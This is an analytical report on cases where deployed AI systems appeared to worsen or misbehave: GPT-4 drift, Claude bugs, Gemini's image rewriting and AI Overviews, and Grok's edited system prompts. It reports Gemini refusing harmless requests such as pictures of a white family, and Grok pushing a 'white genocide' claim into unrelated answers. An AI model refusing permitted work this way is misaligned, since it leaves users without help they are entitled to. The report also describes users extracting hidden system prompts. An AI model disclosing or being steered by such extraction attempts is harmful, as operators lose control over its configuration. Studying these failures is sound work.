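In the revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what the critics' explanation predicts. The model called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half the numbers are composite.

The March score of 84% is harder to reconcile with their explanation, because calling every number prime would have earned only 50%. Even if the March version got every prime right, it must also have correctly labeled about 340 of the 500 composites.

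The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The other team's composites included numbers like 4,323, which is divisible by 3. A model that spots the easy composites and calls everything else prime would do well on one set and badly on the other. (The March version in fact got 4,323 wrong. It correctly worked out that dividing by 3 gives 1,441, then wrote that there was a remainder.)

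Both teams noticed that the June version often ignored the instruction to think step by step and simply answered yes or no. In the revised paper, the researchers also asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without an instruction to reason, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The two versions did about equally well without the instruction, so nearly all of the decline came from the fact that the instruction barely helped the June version.

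This looks more like a change in behavior than a lost ability, but the behavior that changed was what had made the model good at the task. Settling the question would require a prompt that still got the June version to reason properly. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were enough to do this.

The evidence for a training cause is fairly good. The researchers gave both snapshots the same prompts, and the behavior changed with the snapshot. They also checked that the difference wasn't just random. When they asked each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice, the March version's answers differed 2.8% of the time and the June version's 7.0%, but 27% of its opinions changed between March and June.

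Dated snapshots made this comparison possible, but an ordinary model name doesn't guarantee a fixed version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations flipped. OpenAI can change the version behind such a name, so outsiders need other ways to check which model they are talking to.

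### "Laziness" and a day of nonsense

By late 2023 the usual complaint about GPT-4 was that it had become lazy. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* that users were getting incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a second post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said that the model had not somehow changed itself. It said that only some prompts might be getting worse answers, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

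That explanation is coherent, because a fault introduced in the November version could take weeks to become obvious. However, OpenAI's statement covered only the model. The company didn't say whether it had changed the system prompt or the serving software since November 11. Users had also been complaining for months before that date.

Some users proposed the "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December and did less itself when given a December date. This would explain how an unchanged model could start doing less work: training created the tendency, and the date triggered it. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, found that GPT-4 Turbo gave longer answers when given a date in May than when given one in December, CIO Dive reported. But the difference was only about 5%, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT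 getting lazier over the holidays?*, and some users couldn't reproduce it. Even if the effect was real, a 5% difference in length would hardly explain why a model would refuse to finish tasks.

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on January 25, announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI presumably thought the cause was in the training, since it tried to fix the problem with a new version of the model. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain what had gone wrong in training or say how much less often the new version left tasks unfinished.

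Later that month, on February 20, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish. One user got a reply that included "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth", according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the gibberish to an optimization OpenAI had introduced in the software that runs the model. The software handles words as numbers. After the change, the small programs that do the arithmetic (called inference kernels) returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the software picked slightly wrong numbers and produced the wrong words.

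The timing supports this, though OpenAI didn't publish data that would let outsiders confirm it. The company reported that it had identified the issue seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and it declared ChatGPT normal again within eight hours. That would be very fast for retraining a model but is ordinary for undoing a software change. Users also wouldn't have mistaken the symptom for a bad habit.

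### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs, 2025

A serving fault is much harder to recognize when the answers still make sense. In late August 2025, many users began complaining that Claude had become worse at programming. The Decoder reported that one Reddit user said it had become "significantly dumber" and had ignored its own plan. Anthropic acknowledged two bugs on September 9 and published a postmortem describing three on September 17.

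The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) calls it a context window routing error (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The incident report on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had described the share affected from August 5 to September 4 as "a small percentage". These descriptions can both be true because, according to the incident report, the effect grew from August 29.

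The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused errors in choosing the next word, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. It affected a step called top-k, which narrows the choice of the next word to the most probable candidates. When this step fails, the software can pick a worse word, which usually produces a poorer answer rather than gibberish. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks. InfoQ gives dates and models for the second and third bugs, but not the share of requests affected.

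Anthropic's routine tests had missed these bugs. In its postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A coding agent may write a faulty line, then correct it and pass the test, but a user watching it work still sees the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the bugs appeared, unless users had submitted them as feedback. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, thought the company lacked unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and relied too heavily on broad evaluations of the model.

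User reports filled part of this gap, and Anthropic thanked people for details that had helped it "identify and isolate these bugs". But the reports were confusing, because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware and affected a different set of models. A user could easily have encountered two of the bugs and described them as one decline.

The strongest evidence for a configuration cause is that the same model kept working properly elsewhere. Even in the worst hour, the routing bug did not affect 84% of Sonnet 4 requests.

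### Claude Code, spring 2026

About six months later, there was a similar wave of complaints about Claude Code. In April 2026, Anthropic traced them to three product changes of different kinds.

One was a March 4 change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. The setting worked as designed, so the change was a decision rather than a bug. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company reversed the change on April 7.

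The next problem was a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it did what it did. From March 26, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

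Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when testing the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The last change was the instruction to keep replies short, which lasted from April 16 to April 20. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a drop. It found the 3% loss only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A loss that small is easy to miss because test scores vary by chance. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, two runs of the same system can easily differ by three percentage points.

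The evidence that configuration caused the problems is better here than in most incidents. Programmers who used the same models directly through the API didn't have these problems, and removing the prompt instruction without changing the model is close to a controlled experiment.

Outsiders also had unusually good data, because Claude Code keeps session records on the user's machine. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude was reasoning less and had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing almost immediately.

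Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Cherny's point could explain an apparent drop in reasoning, but not why the model read fewer files.

InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave. The dates match less closely, because she placed the shift between late February and early March, and only the lower default falls near that period. In early February, Claude had also started setting its own amount of reasoning, a change that Cherny mentioned but Anthropic's postmortem did not list as a cause.

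Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code had been sloppy and had ignored instructions for two weeks, even though he had set the effort to maximum. The default effort setting therefore doesn't explain his complaint. The bug that deleted reasoning would fit his description, but nobody has confirmed that it affected his sessions.

### Accusations of deliberate downgrading

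In each of these years, some users suspected the company of secretly making the model worse to save money. OpenAI flatly denied this in 2023, and many who had complained took the denial as gaslighting. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that he and his co-authors were not suggesting that OpenAI had secretly degraded GPT-4 to save money, although their study seemed to prove the users right. Comparing two snapshots can show that behavior changed, but not why the company changed it.

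In September 2025, Anthropic issued a broader denial, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and that bugs alone had caused the problems. Outsiders couldn't verify the company's intentions, but it supported its account with dates, affected models and code examples, which made the denial more credible.

The 2026 case is less clear. Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which may well be true of the weights. But it had deliberately chosen a default setting that scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests, so customers who kept the default got worse results from the same weights. Whether that counts as degrading the model depends on whether "the model" means the weights or the product.

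There were also reasons to suspect a shortage of computing power. Nolan noted that Anthropic had suffered outages, tightened usage limits at busy times and signed fewer large data-center deals than some rivals. Cherny had said the default was lowered because users found Claude was consuming too many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while the postmortem focused more on the long waits. These explanations are compatible, since longer reasoning takes more time and more tokens. But longer reasoning also costs Anthropic more, so lowering the default would have made sense even without the complaints.

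Commenters on Hacker News also doubted the explanation for clearing old reasoning, and one called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Cherny answered that resuming a very long session after an hour could use up a large part of a customer's allowance, because the software had to process the whole conversation again. The bug itself did not save money, because it deleted reasoning on every turn and so forced the software to keep reprocessing text it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

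## Google's Gemini images and AI Overviews, 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, formerly called Bard. Three weeks later, it stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. In May, Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results to everyone in the United States, and one of them recommended eating rocks. A senior executive published an explanation each time, the second by the end of May. Outsiders could work out much of the mechanism behind the image problem, although Google's explanation was vague about it. The explanation of the search answers was more specific but much harder to check.

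### What Gemini drew and what it refused to draw

Users who asked Gemini for historical figures often got inaccurate pictures. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* mentions racially diverse Nazis, Vikings and American Founding Fathers. When one user asked for the King of England, Gemini produced a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*.

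Gemini also refused requests that seemed harmless. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* described a user who asked for a white family and was told that Gemini was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", though it drew a Black family when asked for one. In Fox's tests, white people seemed to be the only racial group it wouldn't show. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* reported that the Associated Press found Gemini also would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

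On Wednesday, February 21, Google said that the feature was "missing the mark". The next morning it paused all images of people.

### What Google meant by "tuning"

On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Someone who asks for a person walking a dog may want variety, he wrote, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and wrongly treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

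Raghavan didn't blame users for provoking the system, and he acknowledged that Google had wanted the variety but had applied it badly.

He didn't say what Google had tuned. The chatbot passed each request to a separate image generator called Imagen 2, and Google could have fine-tuned either model to favor variety, which would be a training cause. Or it could have left the weights alone and given the chatbot written instructions to add ethnicities to users' requests before passing them on, which would be a configuration cause.

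Journalists interpreted "tuning" as either training or configuration. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024) had the subheading "Google executive pins blame on 'fine-tuning' error", which suggests training. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), published before Raghavan's post, attributed the fault to hidden prompts and suggested changing the system instructions. It quoted Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, promising to "further tune" the feature for historical subjects, which could mean changing either its training or its configuration.

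Raghavan's phrase "over time" is also odd, because it makes it sound as if the model became more cautious without Google changing it. The feature had been public for three weeks, and a model's weights don't change by themselves. If the model had become more cautious, Google had retrained it, rewritten its instructions or tightened a filter, either during development or after the launch.

### The evidence for prompt rewriting

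If the system rewrites prompts, the chatbot might turn a user's request for a medieval king into "a South Asian medieval king" and send that to Imagen 2, which draws what the new prompt describes. The user sees the picture but not the rewritten prompt. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described the chatbot's role in much this way.

The first public sign of this came before the scandal. McKay, in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, reported that about two weeks earlier Peter Gostev, an AI expert, had posted a prompt on LinkedIn that got Gemini to reveal the instructions behind its images. Gostev observed that Google explicitly added different ethnicities when it modified a user's request. Nobody was yet trying to explain Gemini's images of Black Nazis, so this evidence is less likely to reflect what people hoped to find.

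After the pictures spread, more users questioned the chatbot about them. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse, It Does* quoted a reply from Gemini, given after some prodding, that it had added words such as "diverse", "South Asian" and "non-binary" to a request for a leprechaun. This is weaker evidence, because the prodding may have suggested the answer.

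An accidental disclosure is more convincing. Alex Kolicich asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined to draw one but offered a description that would include the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", according to Know Your Meme. Kolicich had mentioned none. The likeliest explanation is that Gemini was responding to text that Google's software had added and mistook it for part of the request. (Kolicich himself guessed that Google had fine-tuned the model.)

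Some users also reported revealing the hidden words without relying on what the chatbot said about itself. They asked for an image of a medieval English king "with a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished, and the hidden words appeared on the sign.

If Google edited users' prompts to diversify the people in its images, it was not the first company to do so. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E would produce a more diverse mix of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified neither race nor gender. Ars Technica explained that OpenAI did this by inserting words into the prompt. Ars had noticed something similar when it tested Meta's image generator in December 2023. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* added that ChatGPT had edited the writer's prompts in the same way when using DALL-E 3.

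DALL-E 3 is useful here because outsiders could read its rewritten prompts and compare them with the pictures. Baum and Villasenor tested it in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024).

| What they typed | Typical rewritten prompt | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | begins "A diverse group" | slightly fewer than half of 20 showed some ethnic diversity |
| "rich people" | doesn't mention diversity | 10 pictures, generally not diverse |
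| "a successful person" | doesn't mention ethnicity, gender or age | 20 pictures, all apparently of young white men |

The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition. The last row is the most informative, because none of the 20 rewritten prompts specified the person's race, sex or age. Baum and Villasenor concluded that those stereotypes came from how the image generator processed the prompt. At least in OpenAI's system, then, the image model introduced the skew, and the attempt to correct it was made by changing the prompt.

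None of this proves that Gemini worked the same way, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities noted at the time that outsiders didn't know for certain. But Google came close to confirming it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). Platformer advertised a podcast interview in which he would discuss why Gemini rewrites users' prompts. Google also seems to have continued the practice. In November 2025, Willison quoted text that a programmer had extracted from a later Google image model. It includes rules for rewriting prompts, though the quoted rules concern language and translation, not ethnicity.

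Gemini therefore very likely rewrote prompts. Google could have produced the same pictures by giving the chatbot written instructions or by fine-tuning it to write more varied prompts. Gostev's discovery is evidence for written instructions. The speed of the repair also points that way, though less clearly. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that five days after the pause, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was already seeing "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts".

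A direct test would be to send the same requests to Imagen 2 with and without the chatbot in between. If the medieval kings were white without the chatbot, its additions to the requests caused the difference. Google could easily have run this test, but Raghavan reported no such comparison.

### The refusals need a separate explanation

Adding "South Asian" to a request explains why Gemini would draw a South Asian king, but not why it would refuse to draw a white family and then say that the request might promote harmful stereotypes. Raghavan was right to give the refusals a separate cause, but "more cautious" only describes them.

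Fox's side-by-side tests suggest that Gemini treated groups differently, whereas general caution about race should have led it to refuse requests for every group. *Experiment 1 with Gemini* (2024), a transcript, is weaker evidence that it sometimes did. A user who had asked for a picture of people at a presentation told Gemini to "use only black people", and Gemini objected that this "promotes harmful segregation". But this is a single conversation, and the word "only" may have prompted the objection.

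Neither kind of evidence shows how often this happened. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that Gemini would sometimes refuse a request and sometimes accept it for no clear reason, so a single screenshot could exaggerate the problem. A fair test would have involved sending each request perhaps fifty times, changing only the ethnicity, but outsiders could no longer do this after Google switched the feature off.

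At least some of the blocking looks like the work of a crude filter. NPR noted in a segment carried by LAist that Gemini refused requests for Nazis but accepted "1940s German soldier". A system that applied the reasons for blocking Nazi pictures would presumably have treated both requests alike. Such a filter would be a configuration cause, separate from the rewriting.

Mowshowitz called Google's explanation "highly disingenuous". He objected that Raghavan didn't say how the refusals arose or how Google could have failed to notice them. He also pointed out that Gemini had similar trouble with text. It would argue for one side of some political questions but not the other, and it answered evasively when asked whether Elon Musk or Hitler had done more harm to society. Google had said nothing about the text problems when he wrote.

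No image generator was involved in these answers, so rewriting image prompts can't have caused them. They might have come from the chatbot's training or its general instructions, and if so, the same source may have contributed to the image refusals. In his post, Raghavan treats the whole affair as a fault in one feature of one app, which he described as separate from Google's "underlying AI models". That may be true of the historical pictures, but it is much less certain for the refusals.

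### Too little testing

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a simpler explanation at a hackathon in San Francisco shortly afterward. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, and he thought it was "mostly due to not thorough testing". The remark circulated widely and appears to be genuine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, quoted it from a video of the event, and the transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* has the same words about testing.

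Inadequate testing can explain why Google released the feature, however, but not why the feature produced those pictures. Brin's remark is therefore compatible with Raghavan's post. Brin admitted that testing had been inadequate, which Raghavan only implied when he promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back.

Brin also said that anyone who tests a model hard enough will find "weird corner cases". That is true, but it describes this failure poorly. A request for a German soldier from 1943 is straightforward, and a tester who tried a few dozen historical prompts would probably have noticed the problem.

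Others offered explanations. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarized by SiliconANGLE, the feature passed several internal reviews, but Google didn't test all the ways it could produce unexpected results. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told NPR that Google tests its products on employees who are "in the same bubble". Dave Willner, an informed outsider who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google probably hadn't given its staff the resources to solve it "in the time available".

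Later accounts from insiders support the idea that Google rushed. Android Authority summarized a report that employees who tested an uncensored version of the image generator had found serious problems, including with the prompt "rapist", and had asked for more time. It also reported that managers had overruled warnings before Bard launched. Google answered that no team with a say in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against one. That denial doesn't cover testers who had concerns but no formal say.

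Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reported a more serious allegation, that reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe and that a director had edited their findings before passing them to senior management. The allegation came from one anonymous person and concerned the review of the chatbot before its release, not the image feature, so it is weak evidence about the images.

The best internal document to emerge was Pichai's February 27 memo to staff, which Albergotti (2024) made public in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes, better launch processes, and more evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). He didn't explain what had caused the bias, but Google would have had little reason to reorganize how it launches products if it had thought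 the only problem was a bad instruction. In April, Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* that the company was standardizing launch requirements for AI features and moving some of its responsible-AI teams closer to the people who build the models.

### Politics, culture and a known bias

Many critics thought that testing was irrelevant because Google had got what it wanted. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, attacked Gemini's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, published by From the New World, used Google's paper on Gemini to argue that the company had intentionally trained an anti-white model. The investor Paul Graham blamed the company's culture rather than a plan, calling the pictures "a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture".

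Google wanted varied pictures, as both Krawczyk and Raghavan said. The dispute is over whether it also wanted Gemini to override historical fact and explicit requests. The uneven refusals are the best evidence that it did, since Gemini's replies attributed them to its guidelines.

The historical pictures are evidence against a deliberate political aim, since it's hard to see what aim a picture of a Black Nazi would serve. Ars Technica cited the complaint that some of the pictures erased the history of racial discrimination. Google also paused the feature within a day of its first public statement rather than defending the pictures. Quartz reported that Brin said Google didn't know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" but that it wasn't intentional. He had an obvious interest in denying intent, though admitting that Google didn't know the cause was also unflattering.

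Explanations based on company culture are harder to test than those based on intent, because almost any failure at a large company could be blamed on its culture afterward. Culture might still explain why nobody objected in time, which is close to Sheth's point about the bubble.

The last explanation is that Google was trying to correct a bias it knew about. When DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, users quickly found that the prompt "CEOs" produced mostly white men and "angry man" produced Black men. Image generators learn such associations from their training pictures. As Platformer pointed out, editing prompts is cheaper than collecting better pictures, although Adobe did pay photographers to take thousands of photos for its own generator.

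This explanation has the most support and fits the evidence for rewriting. Training left image generators with a skew, and Google seems to have corrected for it with a rule that ignored context. A rule that exempted historical subjects would have avoided the worst pictures, though the skew would have remained. OpenAI's experience suggests that this was possible. Its early insertions also gave awkward results, but according to Ars Technica, it later refined them enough to mostly avoid the problem. The pictures therefore did not result from a capability limit.

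Raghavan nevertheless ended his post with something close to a capability explanation. He wrote that hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) are a known challenge for all language models and that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". This was fair as a general warning, but Gemini's images of medieval kings weren't random mistakes and most likely resulted from an instruction to vary the kings' appearance.

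### Rocks and glue

Raghavan advised people who wanted reliable information to use Google Search, where "separate systems" found high-quality material. Less than three months later, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are generated by a language model, at the top of search results.

Google's AI Overviews feature answers a question in a few sentences with links to its sources. Soon after the launch, users posted screenshots of answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Google was defensive at first, according to Search Engine Roundtable. At the end of May, its head of Search, Liz Reid, published a detailed explanation titled *AI Overviews*.

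Reid explained that the language model doesn't answer from its training alone. Google's ranking systems first look for relevant pages, and the model writes an answer that those pages support. For this reason, she wrote, AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate. She attributed most of their errors to misreading the question, misreading the language of a web page, or having little good material to work with.

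The answer about eating rocks was an example of too little material. Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few websites discuss the question seriously. Reid called this a "data void". The system based its answer on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The answer about glue came from a discussion forum, where people often give good first-hand advice but also make jokes.

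Reid also wrote that many of the screenshots were fake, and that Google had never shown the answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression. But she confirmed that the rocks answer was real and accepted the glue advice as an example of what forums had contributed, so the two best-known cases were not among the fakes.

### Was it the model, the search or the launch?

The rocks answer resulted from two failures. The search system selected a satirical page, and the language model treated it as factual. Reid emphasized the first. She wrote that the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites on the topic, which makes it sound as if the model read carefully but had poor sources. But most adults would recognize an article that recommended eating rocks as a joke, even if they could find few other articles on the topic, so the shortage of sources does not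 fully explain the error.

Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, emphasized gullibility, which he called "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). Google's feature apparently couldn't tell that it shouldn't repeat ideas from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, or jokes from Reddit. On this view, the errors came from a capability limit that better search results would only hide.

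Someone could test this by giving the same model the satirical article by itself and asking whether the author was serious. If the model recognized the joke, it had the ability, and the fault lay in a setup that asked it only to summarize. If it failed however the question was worded, Willison was right about that model. Reid reported no such test, and outsiders had no separate access to the customized model Google used.

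Google's repairs are only a rough guide to the cause. The company made more than a dozen changes, and Reid's examples included better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and showing no overview for some kinds of query. These changes mostly affect which sources the model is given and when it answers. Like Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations, they would reduce bad answers under almost any explanation. But they suggest that a strict capability limit does not fully explain the errors, because Google could hardly limit satire unless some part of its system could recognize it.

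The repairs also make it easier to argue that Google launched too early, because the company took about two weeks to add restrictions that it could, in principle, have had from the start. Reid said Google had tested extensively, with red-teaming, samples of typical questions and a share of real search traffic, but that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Microsoft had said much the same about Bing.

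This is a reasonable defense of the tests on typical questions, which would never have included one about eating rocks, but a weaker defense of the red-teaming. Red-teamers are supposed to ask strange questions, and Google, as a search company, knew that the web contained many jokes and much bad advice. Still, a tester could have tried hundreds of absurd questions without finding one whose only good match was a satirical article on a geology company's website.

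Outsiders had few ways to test Reid's account. They could confirm on Google Trends, as she suggested, that the rocks question was new. She also invited people to check screenshots by running the searches themselves, but Google had already changed the system and removed some answers, so a normal result couldn't show whether the same search had produced a strange answer a week earlier.

Her figures are also less informative than they look. Reid wrote that the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, the short extracts Google had long shown above its results, but she gave no accuracy rate for either. The comparison also leaves out that a snippet shows a website's own words, which may make it obvious that the page is a joke, while an overview rewrites them in a neutral tone.

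She gave only one number, saying that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had led to a violation of Google's content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it leaves out answers that were badly wrong but neither harmful nor obscene. It also counts each distinct query once, no matter how many people searched for it.

Reid gave more detail than Raghavan had, naming specific failures, describing how the feature worked and listing repairs. But she was less direct about responsibility. Raghavan had written that Google's own tuning was at fault, whereas Reid mostly pointed to odd questions, satirical articles, sarcastic forum users and people who faked screenshots. Google could not control these, but it had decided which questions would get an AI answer and which websites the answer could rely on.

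## Grok's altered instructions, February and May 2025

Google acknowledged that its strange pictures came from a deliberate effort that it had carried out badly. In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, twice gave a different kind of explanation for the behavior of its chatbot, Grok, saying that someone inside the company had changed the system prompt without permission. Grok has its own app, but it also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when anyone tags it in a thread.

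### The order to ignore sources, February

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and users soon noticed that it was hard on its owner. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), it called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Donald Trump first. An xAI employee confirmed the death-penalty answer, and the company added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject while it looked for the root cause. Staff were evidently used to making quick repairs this way.

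That weekend, a user asked Grok 3 who the "biggest disinformation spreader" on X was and demanded to see its instructions, Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credited the screenshots to an X user known as Wyatt Walls.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

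There is little reason to doubt the configuration cause here, since outsiders had read the instruction and the developer admitted to it. The account of who was to blame is thinner. An employee's previous job doesn't explain how one person could change what every user saw. The Decoder also reported that the change had slipped through a review before a larger update, which is hard to square with an employee who consulted nobody. Babuschkin pointed to the visible prompt as proof of xAI's openness, although the same prompt told Grok never to display it. (He said that line was only there to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.)

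If the instruction alone had kept Grok from naming Musk, removing it should have brought back the old answers. But when The Decoder asked again in April who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that it was difficult to say, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed, so The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the cause was fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt. Because two models with different weights gave the same evasive answer, the cause might instead be something they shared, such as a filter or the search results, though xAI could have retrained both. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such controls.

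### "White genocide" in answers about baseball, May

According to xAI, the second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. That day, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, which a South African court had dismissed that year as "imagined". Musk, who comes from South Africa, often repeats such claims. On May 12, Trump had announced the arrival of a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

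*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) gives examples of Grok bringing up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the correct number, then added a paragraph on attacks against white farmers. Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game *Fortnite*, and Grok did so before turning to South Africa.

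The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. When Fortune asked about the claim on Thursday, Grok called it "widely debunked". Late that night, after ignoring reporters for more than a day, xAI posted its explanation. The company said an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

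xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Why an inserted instruction fits

If someone adds an instruction about white farmers in South Africa to the system prompt, the model receives it with every question, whether the question is about a pitcher's salary or a dog. The model responds to the whole input, so it may answer the question and then follow the instruction. Once someone deletes the instruction, new conversations are normal.

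A prompt edit accounts for the sudden start and end of the behavior. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the prompt is what you would do to change a bot's output very fast without caring about the side effects. Timing alone can't rule out every alternative, because a company can also deploy new weights in the morning and withdraw them in the afternoon. But it would have to train those weights first, so one employee would be less likely to make such a change hastily or in secret.

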